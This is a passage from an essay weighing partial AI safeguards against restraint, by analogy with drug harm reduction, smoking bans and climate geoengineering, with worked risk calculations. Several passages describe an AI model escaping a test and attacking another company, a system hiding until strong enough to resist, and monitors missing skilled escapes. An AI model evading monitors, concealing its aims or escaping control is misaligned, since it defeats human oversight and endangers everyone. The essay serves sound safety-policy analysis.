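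Pressure from investors also makes restraint harder. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A developer that has raised money on such hopes has to explain any delay to its investors. This pressure resembles drug dependence in that stopping becomes more painful the longer the company has gone on. But a law that applied to every company would remove much of the fear of losing customers to a competitor, whereas outlawing heroin doesn't relieve a user's withdrawal.

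Rivalry between countries is the most serious obstacle to stopping. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A country that thinks its rival will continue has less reason to stop, even if it fears AI.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith argues that governments and companies should create the means to restrain AI development, which he calls "building the brakes", even if they don't yet need to use them. His basic reason is that safety research takes time, and if making a system safe takes longer than a race allows, racing leads to disaster.

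He also disputes the assumption that rival countries will always race. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence, a 60% chance if only your rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. If your rival rushes, you have good reason to rush too, because you would rather be first. But if your rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

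If a country values a world it leads at 1 and extinction at 0, rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Going slowly together is worth 0.9 × m, where m is the value of a world in which neither country dominates. Rushing against a slow rival is therefore better only if m is less than about 0.56, so the country would have to consider sharing power at most slightly more than half as good as leading the world.

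On these figures, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so assuming that the other will race can help start a race. As Carlsmith acknowledges, though, the figures are illustrations, and a government that thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero will rush whatever its rival does. The hard part is persuading the least worried government, which is the most likely to rush, just as the developer that thinks the risk is smallest is the most likely to go first.

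The main argument against restraint is that it lets less careful developers take the lead. In Grace's version, campaigns for slower progress mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones get ahead. This is a strong objection to one careful company dropping out, but a much weaker objection to a national law, which can bind careless companies too. Carlsmith is therefore fairly hopeful about national regulation. He suggests that an independent body could approve each new stage of development, as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any.

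The objection becomes strong again when countries have to agree to stop. An international body might need to see how a new American system works to judge whether it is safe, but the United States would fear that Chinese inspectors would pass the details home. The more the inspectors see, the more the agreement could help secret projects catch up. Carlsmith accepts that democratic countries could lose their lead through restraint, and that a body strong enough to enforce it worldwide could concentrate power dangerously. He still thinks the option is worth preparing, and he wants technical safety research to continue meanwhile.

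### If restraint is impossible, costly or possible later

If nobody can stop AI development, the case for safeguards that are easy to adopt is at its strongest, because there is no chance of restraint for them to undermine. Such a safeguard is worth having unless developers respond to it by taking enough extra risk to cancel out its benefit, an effect known as risk compensation.

If restraint is possible, a safeguard could do harm by making restraint less likely. For example, politicians might drop plans for a limit because a modest safety measure had reassured them. Suppose that restraint would remove the danger completely and has probability p. If the risk without restraint is R, the overall risk is (1 − p)R. Now suppose a safeguard cuts R by a tenth but lowers the probability of restraint to q. The overall risk becomes (1 − q) × 0.9R, which is lower than before only if p − q is less than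 (1 − p)/9. The more likely restraint was in the first place, the smaller the drop in its probability that would cancel the safeguard's benefit.

| Chance of restraint before the safeguard | Chance below which the safeguard increases the risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 78% |

If the chance of restraint is 5%, a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth having even if it eliminates that chance. If the chance is 50%, the same safeguard does harm if it lowers the chance by more than about six percentage points. People who think restraint is likely therefore have much more reason to worry about false reassurance than people who think it is hopeless. Nobody has measured how far safeguards reduce support for restraint, and some might increase it by revealing how dangerous a system is.

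Restraint may also be possible but not worthwhile, because delay postpones any cures and other benefits of safe AI and leaves people exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts only other threats to civilisation or also the deaths of people alive today. Cheap safeguards could weaken the case for delay if they have already removed most of the danger. If the remaining danger is large and researchers are making quick progress in reducing it, delay is more worthwhile, and the safeguards are no substitute for it.

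If restraint is impossible now but may become possible after a frightening incident or a change of government, safeguards can reduce the danger in the meantime, much as Dutch drug policy tried to limit the damage until users could stop. The most useful safeguards would also make a later halt easier. For example, evaluators inside a company can check whether it obeys a limit, and a register of chips would help a government find the data centres it needs to inspect. Waiting has a drawback, because each improvement in efficiency lets a developer do more with unmonitored chips.

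## What changes when the risk falls on people who did not choose it?

The two main arguments for harm reduction are that adults who risk their own lives deserve respect and help whether or not they stop, and that the approach leads to less harm overall. The first does not cover a company that endangers everyone else, but the second may, because a safeguard protects bystanders whether or not they agreed to the danger.

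A developer also has different incentives from a drug user. It keeps much of the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the danger, so there is more reason to regulate it and less reason to trust its assurances.

### Respect and less harm

Kleinig (2008), in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, explains that people hesitate to force safety on adults for their own good because adults have their own views about what is good for them and can usually take responsibility for the risks they choose. *The case for an autonomy prior in global health* treats this emphasis on autonomy as a key part of harm reduction's moral outlook, and illustrates it with the phrase "any positive change", attributed to the early activist Dan Bigg. A drug user can reasonably decide which changes count as positive, but it would be odd to give an AI developer the same freedom when other people's lives are at stake.

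In *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer*, the philosopher Nicholas King (2020) goes further, arguing that harm reduction is really based on compassion and respect for the worst-off, and that its supporters added the argument about total harm afterwards. He doubts that needle exchanges and consumption rooms would do well if officials compared them with all other uses of the same money. He also asks what would happen if free naloxone turned out to increase drug use. Someone who supports naloxone only because it reduces total harm might have to stop supporting it, while someone who supports it out of compassion could continue.

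Supporters of cheap AI safeguards cannot fall back on compassion for the developer, because that was never their reason for supporting them. If a safeguard increased the total risk, there would be no reason left to provide it.

King also accuses supporters of harm reduction of counting the harms they can easily measure, such as overdose deaths, and ignoring others, such as a neighbour's distress. To avoid that mistake, anyone who defends AI safeguards by their results should count the failures a safeguard prevents as well as any false reassurance it gives politicians and any help it gives a reckless company in recruiting staff.

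In *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, Weinstock (2020) distinguishes two situations that call for harm reduction. In one, reasonable people disagree about whether an activity is wrong, so a ban would show too little respect for those who think it acceptable. In the other, a ban would be right in principle but is impossible or too costly to enforce. Weinstock prefers to base harm reduction on disagreement, partly because that fits its nonjudgmental approach to drug users. If enforcement is the only obstacle, the ban remains the ideal, and governments can return to it as soon as it becomes practical.

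That is a drawback for drug users, who may not want to live under the threat of a ban, but it suits the AI case. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario can install safeguards without approving of their company, and they would no longer have a reason to settle for safeguards if somebody gained the power to stop the company.

Reasonable people also disagree about AI, since it may bring both cures and catastrophe. Weinstock wants citizens and their representatives to work out a compromise when they disagree, which requires consulting them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting the acceptable level of risk themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for how it decides what risk to tolerate. It found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators, or compared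 its standard with those of other industries.

### Drug use also endangers other people

Drug use, like AI, can harm people who did not choose the risk. HIV can pass from someone who injects drugs to a sexual partner, and from a mother to her baby, so clean needles also protect people who have never injected. Drug services can also harm people who don't use them. Opponents complain of discarded syringes and disorder, and King adds lower property values nearby. He also counts it as a harm that saving drug users' lives keeps dealers in business. In British Columbia, prescribed tablets may have reached people who were never patients.

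Governments have sometimes paid for harm reduction mainly to benefit people other than drug users. Kleinig wondered why an Australian government with little sympathy for drug users supported needle programmes, and found the answer in a report the government had commissioned in 2002. According to the report, the programmes saved taxpayers money because needles cost less than treating HIV and hepatitis C. Kleinig thought this was the wrong attitude to people who were suffering. In practice, it also meant that the government paid for needles but not for services that would have helped with the clients' other problems.

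His complaint does not apply to AI. A programme that makes a developer safer purely for the sake of outsiders neglects nobody, because the outsiders are the people who need protection.

Drug use and AI development distribute danger differently. An overdose is most likely to kill the person who took the drug, though family and friends suffer too. If an AI developer with 8,000 employees caused a catastrophe that threatened all 8 billion people, only one in every million people at risk would work there.

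Consent is also harder to establish. Drivers endanger one another, but most benefit from being allowed to drive, so one might argue that each accepts the risk from the rest. *The Ethics of Killing in a Pandemic*, an essay about people who unknowingly spread a virus, examines this kind of mutual risk. The consent argument works poorly for AI, because a farmer who has never used a chatbot may benefit from AI one day but poses no comparable danger to its developers.

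### Second-hand smoke and drink-driving

Public health often turns to compulsion when an activity endangers bystanders. In New York, restaurants first asked diners not to smoke, then had to provide separate smoking areas, and finally had to ban smoking altogether. According to Kleinig, the ban succeeded as the argument shifted from non-smokers' comfort to their health and the health of waiters and other staff, who had less choice about where they spent their day.

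Second-hand smoke kills more than 1.2 million people a year, including 65,000 children, according to *Best practices for secondhand smoke and secondhand aerosol protection* (2024). The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for implementation* (2017), which advises countries on how to carry out an international tobacco treaty, calls for laws that make indoor workplaces and public places completely smoke-free. According to the guidelines, ventilation, air filters, designated smoking areas and voluntary policies do not protect people. The World Health Organization (2025) reports that 11 countries in its European region still allow smoking in many venues.

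These bans leave smokers free to smoke elsewhere, and drink-driving laws let people drink as long as they don't drive afterwards. Both stop the activity only where it endangers others, which makes them easier to accept.

AI has no obvious equivalent of going outside to smoke. A developer could test a dangerous system on isolated computers, but OpenAI's model broke out of a test and attacked another company. Isolation that weak still leaves other people exposed, as a smoking room with a leaky door does. If a system is dangerous enough, not building it may be the only way to remove the risk to others.

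However, the smoking rules do not show that AI safeguards are pointless. WHO rejected ventilation because it failed to protect people and a ban would work much better. Where no government will impose a ban, even a fan that removed half the smoke would be better than nothing.

Drink-driving shows that a government can forbid an activity and still reduce its harm. Kleinig counts random breath tests as harm reduction, along with campaigns that encourage friends to choose a driver who will stay sober. King imagines a special emergency team for drunk drivers who crash, and thinks most people would find that a harmful mixed message. But ordinary ambulances already pick up drunk drivers, and few people take this as approval of drink-driving, because the police can still arrest the driver.

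No comparable law limits how much risk of catastrophe AI developers may create. Safety researchers who help a reckless company may therefore seem to approve of its conduct, whereas an ambulance crew does not seem to approve of what its patients did. A clear legal limit would make it easier for researchers to help without giving that impression.

Kleinig adds that compulsion must be effective. He expects forcing safety measures on people who use illegal drugs to drive them further underground, whereas seat-belt and helmet laws have generally succeeded. AI developers would find it harder to hide than drug users do.

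### Why a developer accepts more risk than the public would

Suppose a company can release a system that, if all goes well, will earn it $200 billion and bring everyone else $800 billion in benefits. If the system causes a catastrophe, the company loses its entire value of $2 trillion, and the world as a whole, including the company, loses $100 trillion.

Let p be the chance of catastrophe, G the gain if all goes well and L the loss if it doesn't. Releasing the system is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which rearranges to

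p < G / (G + L)

| | Company | World as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if all goes well | $0.2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $2 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 9.1% | 1.0% |

At any risk between about 1% and 9%, the company gains on average from a release that leaves the world worse off. This is moral hazard in its original sense, since other people will bear most of the harm. Drug users have much less of this incentive, because they cannot pass the risk of their own death on to anyone else.

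The people who run the company would presumably be in danger too, which should make them more careful. But even if they counted their own lives and families as another $8 trillion in losses, the highest risk worth taking would be about 2%, twice what the public would accept. The gap remains, though they value their own survival as much as anyone does, because they leave out most of the other people who would be harmed.

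The same gap makes a company spend too little on safety. Suppose the risk is 6% and a safeguard would reduce it to 4%. The company's average gain from the release would rise from $68 billion to $112 billion, so it would pay at most $44 billion for the safeguard. The world's average loss would fall from about $5.1 trillion to $3.0 trillion, so the safeguard is worth about $2 trillion to the world. Outsiders therefore have good reason to develop the safeguard themselves and give it to the company, much as a city gives out free needles.

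Even with the safeguard, the world would be better off without the release. A rule that prevented it would save the remaining $3 trillion. If the risk had started at 12%, the company would have held the system back. With a safeguard that cut the risk to 8%, it would release the system, at an average cost to the world of about $7 trillion.

The figures are invented, and no sum of money properly represents the loss of millions of lives. A company might also care about the public, or overestimate the danger. But the gap exists whenever a company receives a larger share of the benefits than of the losses, whatever the exact numbers.

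### Does a developer resemble the user or the supplier?

An AI developer is like a drug user in that it continues despite the danger, but it is also a supplier, because it sells and advertises a product and earns more as more people buy it.

The distinction between users and suppliers matters because public health treats them very differently. Needle exchanges welcome people who inject heroin, but dealers have no equivalent service. Tobacco suppliers are legal companies, and WHO advises governments to be suspicious of them. Its guidelines recommend that tobacco companies regularly report on production, marketing and lobbying, and face mandatory penalties for false information. They also say governments should not give the companies tax breaks or join any programme the companies describe as socially responsible. WHO reasons that selling tobacco conflicts with public health, so a tobacco company's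 good works mainly improve its image.

Critics of AI developers make a similar charge. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers who then improve their systems. In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a discussion about whether anyone at these companies should work on safety, one critic replied that limiting how the systems are used would certainly help. But if safety staff cannot hope to keep up with the systems' growth, the critic would rather companies hired none and were open about being reckless.

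That last preference is hard to defend if the staff reduce the danger at all, but it makes more sense if they do little except reassure people. The public cannot easily tell which is the case, because the company knows far more about its systems than outsiders do. Tobacco companies used a similar advantage to market low-tar cigarettes as safer than they were. A drug user who accepts a clean needle, by contrast, is not trying to convince customers or regulators of anything.

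WHO's approach to tobacco would be too hostile to AI developers if governments copied it in full. Cigarettes have few benefits to weigh against the deaths they cause, whereas AI may bring large benefits. A government that refused to work with developers on safety would also lose access to the people best placed to install safeguards. The tobacco rules on disclosure and false information are much easier to apply to AI.

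Makers of aircraft and medicines are probably a better comparison. They sell useful products that can kill people who had no part in designing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the public is most vulnerable to failures in such industries, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing them. The experts assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to the study, voluntary action by developers is insufficient, and the mechanisms that hold other industries to account are new or missing for AI.

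It also gives a practical reason to concentrate on developers. One model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several dangers at once, which is more efficient than asking every possible victim to prepare for each one.

The study compares developers' responsibility to product liability, which makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm its design causes. Liability could work well for a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, because the company would have the money to pay. It would do little about the catastrophe in the example, because the company already loses its entire $2 trillion value, and a court that ordered it to pay $100 trillion could collect nothing more. The highest risk worth taking for the company would still be 9.1%.

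A government has to act before the catastrophe to affect the decision. It could require approval for a release, or fine a company for running too high a risk even if nothing goes wrong. It could also require insurance, but no insurer could cover a loss of $100 trillion. These rules need a reasonable estimate of the risk, and regulators should not rely only on the company that wants to sell the product to provide it.

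### Bystanders benefit from safeguards too

Reducing a risk also benefits people who never agreed to it. If a drunk driver is coming towards you, you want the car to have good brakes, whatever you think of the driver. In some ways the case for AI safeguards is stronger than the case for needle exchange, because the people endangered by an AI developer can't protect themselves by quitting, as a critic of needle exchange might say drug users should.

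The stakes are also much larger. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A safety researcher who refuses to help a reckless company may avoid any connection with its behaviour, but the refusal would expose other people to a higher risk of death, which they did not consent to either.

Some doctors refuse to make a harmful practice safer, even when the victim cannot consent. Health workers cut about a quarter of the girls and women alive today who have undergone female genital mutilation, some 52 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Recommends Code to Outlaw Health Workers from Performing Female Genital Mutilation*. WHO recommends professional codes that forbid health workers from doing this. End FGM EU's *FGM Medicalisation* accepts that cutting by a doctor or nurse may reduce the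 immediate physical harm, but objects that it makes the practice seem legitimate. FIGO, the international federation of obstetricians and gynaecologists, criticises cutting "under the guise of harm reduction" in its statement *Ending Female Genital Mutilation* (2025).

Weinstock also argues that harm reduction should not extend to genital mutilation. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who argued that some compromises are so rotten that we must refuse them even if they would prevent some harm. Margalit was considering whether the Allies should have bargained with the Nazis to save lives. On this view, a society sometimes has to keep a ban that works badly, because giving it up would mean accepting values that no decent society can accept.

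Most AI safety work differs from what these doctors do. A doctor who cuts a girl injures her personally, whereas an employee who installs a monitor on a dangerous system does not make it dangerous. The comparison is more troubling for a careful company that builds such a system itself on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise build a worse one. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* notes that few people worried about pandemics set up virology companies to "do biocontainment better than the competitors".

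The doctors' organisations also have a practical reason to refuse. If cutting in clinics makes the practice more respectable, it may continue for longer and injure more girls in total. The equivalent claim about AI is that safety researchers keep reckless companies going by making them look responsible. Ten resignations would be unlikely to stop a company that barely notices them, but the effect could be much larger if most of its safety staff and many of its best engineers refused to work there. The case for refusing is therefore stronger for a large group acting together than for one worried employee, though nobody has measured how much difference either would make.

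Help for a developer can come with conditions. The ten employees have too little power to ask for much in return, but a government that pays for safety research or lends a company its experts could insist that the company publish its test results and let outsiders check them.

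## What changes when the harm cannot be undone?

An overdose death cannot be undone either, but the rest of the population survives and can find out what went wrong and improve services for people who still use drugs. If a catastrophe ended human control over AI, nobody could try again with better safeguards.

Irreversible harm makes partial safeguards harder to judge. Halving the yearly risk of catastrophe achieves very little if people then live with the remaining risk for twice as long. Any reduction helps if they live with it for the same length of time, however large the remaining risk.

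### Learning from failures

Drug services improved because officials could see the results and change their policies. British Columbia tightened its rules on take-home opioids after reports of diversion. American states kept handing out naloxone while economists argued about whether it encouraged drug use. If the states had been wrong, people would have died, but officials could still have corrected the mistake.

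AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way. After OpenAI's model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, people at both companies could still investigate. But small failures come from systems too weak to take control of anything important. A monitor that catches a clumsy escape may miss a skilled one. To fully test a safeguard against a system capable of taking over, researchers would have to give that system a chance to do so.

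Some catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild and regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that the loss is permanent if one happens. Multiplying the two gives the chance of permanent loss from that kind of catastrophe. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and a quarter of such catastrophes would be permanent, the chance of permanent loss is 5%.

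Suppose a safeguard prevents most recoverable catastrophes and a few permanent ones. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 8%, and half of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent, so the chance of a permanent loss falls to 4%. The average catastrophe is now worse, but the world is safer because both chances have fallen. Anyone who looked only at the severity of the remaining catastrophes would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had done harm.

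### The same risk year after year

If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Years of exposure | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 35% |
| 5% | 10 | 60% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% |

Halving the yearly risk from 10% to 5% raises the chance of avoiding the harm for ten years from 35% to 60%. But if exposure then lasts twenty years instead of ten, the chance falls to 36%, erasing almost all of the gain. The break-even rule applies here too, with years of exposure in place of the amount of drug use. Exposure might last longer because politicians think a safeguard lets them put off a permanent solution.

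If exposure stays the same, every reduction in risk helps. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly risk from 50% to 40%. The chance of surviving ten years rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Survival remains very unlikely, but the safeguard makes it about six times as likely, so the belief that we are probably doomed anyway is a poor reason to refuse it.

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe stays constant, the catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually. At 10% a year, it happens after ten years on average, and halving the risk only extends that to twenty. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, people have to keep reducing the risk. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 81%. A safeguard that cuts the risk once is therefore most valuable if people use the extra time to cut it again or to agree on a halt.

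Developing AI more slowly does not always increase the danger in proportion to the added time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the risk that builds up each month a dangerous system is running from the risk that comes with each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down adds to the first risk but leaves the second unchanged, because developers still pass through the same levels of capability.

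The timing of the extra months also matters. Gan models the 18 months between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year's pause at the start adds only about a 2% risk, because the early system is not very dangerous, and safety researchers learn enough during the pause to cut the later danger by almost two thirds. The total chance of catastrophe over the resulting 30 months falls to 40%.

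Gan took the 40% from the AI Futures Project's forecast for a world with strict regulation and chose the productivity of safety research to match, so the figure is not an independent finding. But the reasoning holds wherever early systems are much safer than later ones and researchers can use the time well. A pause just before the most dangerous stage could also help, but people would have to live with a more dangerous system while the pause lasted.

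The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each leading company to a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If three companies ran at that limit for a year, the combined risk would be about 30%. A monthly cap therefore also needs a limit on how many months companies can stay near it.

### What makes a rescue possible

Naloxone can save someone because an opioid overdose usually takes at least a few minutes to kill, and a person nearby who has not overdosed can give the naloxone. Rescue is also easier because heroin doesn't interfere with the rescuer. People who use opioids alone have nobody to give them naloxone, so carrying a kit may not help them.

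If people lost control of an AI system, they might still have some time to act. A system that needed money, computers or human help would take time to get them, and somebody might notice. But a system that understood the risk of being noticed would have a reason to hide until it was strong enough to resist. It might also interfere with the computers and communications that people would need to respond.

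The second condition is harder to meet. When OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, the rest of the world was unharmed and could have sent help. If a system took control of most of the world's important computers, few people would be outside its reach. A catastrophe that disempowers everyone leaves no unharmed bystander, so any rescue would have to happen earlier.

Some dangers may develop slowly enough to leave years for a response. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between a sudden disaster and an accumulating one. In the second, governments, armies and businesses come to depend on connected AI systems, and society gradually becomes so fragile that one shock can make it collapse. Vredenburgh compares this with the period before a financial crisis, when a bank short of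 cash can borrow from other banks, so its troubles do not prompt stricter rules even as the whole system weakens.

In that case there is plenty of time, but nobody can tell when the emergency began, and the people who might help depend on the same failing systems. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to see whether banks could withstand a shock.

The comparison with naloxone suggests which emergency measures are most worth having. Alarms that detect an escape early give people more time to respond, and backup computers that no AI system can reach help ensure that someone still can. Both would be useful against a limited escape, but neither could be relied on against a system able to defeat them.

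### The value of keeping options open

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, showed why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. Quasi-option value is the benefit of keeping the choice open by waiting. It depends on learning something during the delay that could change the decision.

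The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. Suppose clearing it now would bring in 100 for certain. Keeping it is worth 160 if its plants yield a valuable medicine and 20 if they do not, with an even chance of each. Keeping it is therefore worth 90 on average, so an owner who has to decide today should clear it.

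Now suppose that botanists can settle the question within a year, and that a year's delay reduces the value of clearing to 90. If they find the medicine, the owner keeps the forest and gets 160. If they do not, the owner clears it and gets 90. The average is 125, so waiting is worth 25 more than clearing at once. If the botanists would learn nothing, waiting would lose 10.

The same reasoning applies when a developer decides how to release a model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Delaying publication for six months of testing may be worthwhile if the tests could reveal a serious danger, even when the model looks safe on average.

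The value of the delay is an empirical question. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. For AI, the estimated size and likelihood of a catastrophe could similarly matter more than the added value of flexibility.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone cleared the forest, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) later pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption may not hold for AI. Christiano expected researchers to do most of their useful safety work once they had nearly dangerous systems to study. If people can learn only by building such systems, stopping too early would also prevent that learning.

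Developers can still take a middle course by building a system, studying it and releasing it gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled a powerful new technology whose risks society learns about over time. They found that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and then faster, and that if the damage could be large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. But gradual adoption only helps if early use reveals the danger before the damage becomes irreversible.

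### Precaution and the cost of delay

The strong form of the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this version as "literally paralyzing" because inaction carries risks too. Applied to AI, it would forbid both releasing a system that might escape and delaying one that might cure cancer.

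*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst case is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. Carlsmith's proposal to "build the brakes" fits the first principle.

But delay can also cause irreversible losses. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived if safe, advanced AI had arrived sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, which a patient may reasonably accept if their condition would otherwise be fatal. He finds that, for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

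A rough calculation shows why. The 60 million deaths are about 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of them, and if all that matters is how many people alive today die, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points, which is near the top of Carlsmith's range. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a cut of less than 0.1 points would be enough.

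In many versions of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers have an actual system to examine. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the interests of future generations. Including them would make extinction a much greater loss and could justify a longer delay.

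Both sides can therefore point to something irreversible. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, but he distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. A patient's death during a delay is a unique loss, but the survivors can still decide to speed up. If humanity permanently loses control of AI, it loses that flexibility as well. This is a good reason to give the catastrophe extra, but not unlimited, weight.

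Vredenburgh raises a more practical difficulty. The result of applying the principle depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose regulators forbid any release with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies make 100 releases that each carry a 0.5% chance. Every release passes, but together they carry about a 39% chance of catastrophe. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, given how they have handled climate change. A limit on the total risk would avoid the problem, but regulators would have to decide which companies and years it covered and how to divide it among them.

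### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that some safety measures make a catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. She will soon fall and break a few bones if she doesn't get it, but the chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, and she would perhaps die. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

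In the AI version, a safeguard delays the first serious failure, by which time the system has become more powerful. The authors suggest counting an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
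- Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The conclusion resembles that of Trammell's model, in which safety work can reduce the chance of survival because developers respond by taking more risk. Here the conclusion doesn't depend on that response, because AI keeps getting more powerful while the safeguard holds.

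The conclusion depends on the first premise, that failure is certain. If it is, every early failure that a safeguard prevents must be replaced by a worse one later. If it is not, a safeguard may prevent many early failures permanently. The remaining failures will then be worse on average, because a larger share of them will happen late, but there will be fewer of them. The average power of AI when it fails would no longer show whether the safeguard had made the world better or worse.

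But dropping that premise does not justify every safeguard. Suppose a system is about to fail, and a safeguard would either prevent the failure permanently or delay it until it would do ten times as much damage. The safeguard reduces the expected damage only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing the failure permanently.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than destruction. Using AI to improve safety may not solve this, because even if AI's power to protect generally keeps pace with its power to harm, the power to harm may sometimes get ahead.

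These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they do not make failure certain within any given period. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without failure is about 90%. People could also stop building more powerful systems during that time. The climbing argument is an objection to giving the climber chalk, and someone who accepts it can still try to persuade the climber to come down.

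Others challenge the second premise by accepting that failures will happen and trying to limit the damage, as naloxone does for an overdose. The paper does not object to ordinary measures, such as an antiviral for a virus released by an AI system, provided they do not speed up AI development. But it expresses doubt that anyone could undo a much larger disaster, because damage is easier to cause than to reverse. It adds that such measures may also delay some failures until AI is more powerful.

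They do make an exception for handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab if she slips. A monitor that detects an attempted escape and cuts off the system's access to other computers could work the same way. It might let a company build more powerful systems before the first serious failure, but it could also make that failure less damaging.

The damage may also have an upper limit. Above a certain height any fall is fatal, so chalk that helps the climber go higher no longer makes the fall worse. The authors acknowledge this but suggest that AI could do even worse things than kill everyone. If there is a limit, the argument is strongest against safeguards for systems that cannot yet cause the worst outcome. Once a system can cause it, delaying its failure at least gives people more time.

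The last group, called holists in the paper, object to judging a safeguard by the first failure alone. Some think a failure would teach useful lessons, and others think the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final disaster. The paper's reply is that the case against chalk applies again to every later climb, and that nobody can be confident when weighing such large benefits against such large harms.

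They take another case more seriously. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the town will then be attacked first. They reply that losing the village might have led the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more money, which would bring the final disaster sooner.

How companies and governments react to an early failure determines whether it would prevent a later one. The climber stops after her first fall because she is injured. Warning signs led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some work in 2026, but the scandal over xAI's chatbot did not stop the Pentagon from giving the company a contract. The careless company in Shlegeris's scenario might well carry on after a failure that killed thousands. In that case, withholding a safeguard from the company would lead to those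 deaths without preventing the larger disaster.

Deliberately allowing an accident in the hope of a ban is even harder to defend. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who did this would use the victims merely as a means of protecting other people. The plan would also need an accident bad enough to prompt a ban but small enough for humanity to survive, and the regulator would have no reliable way to arrange that.

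## What happened with partial remedies for other shared dangers?

In most experiments on climate policy, people who hear about a partial remedy still want to remove the underlying danger. Researchers know much less about how governments and companies react. Those reactions matter more for AI, because a few governments and companies will decide whether to hold back.

### Cooling the planet without cutting emissions

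Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space. The leading proposal is to spray sulphur dioxide or a similar substance into the upper atmosphere, cooling the planet as a large volcanic eruption does. This would work quickly and fairly cheaply, but carbon dioxide would keep building up and the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Scientists are also unsure what years of spraying would do to the ozone layer and local weather.

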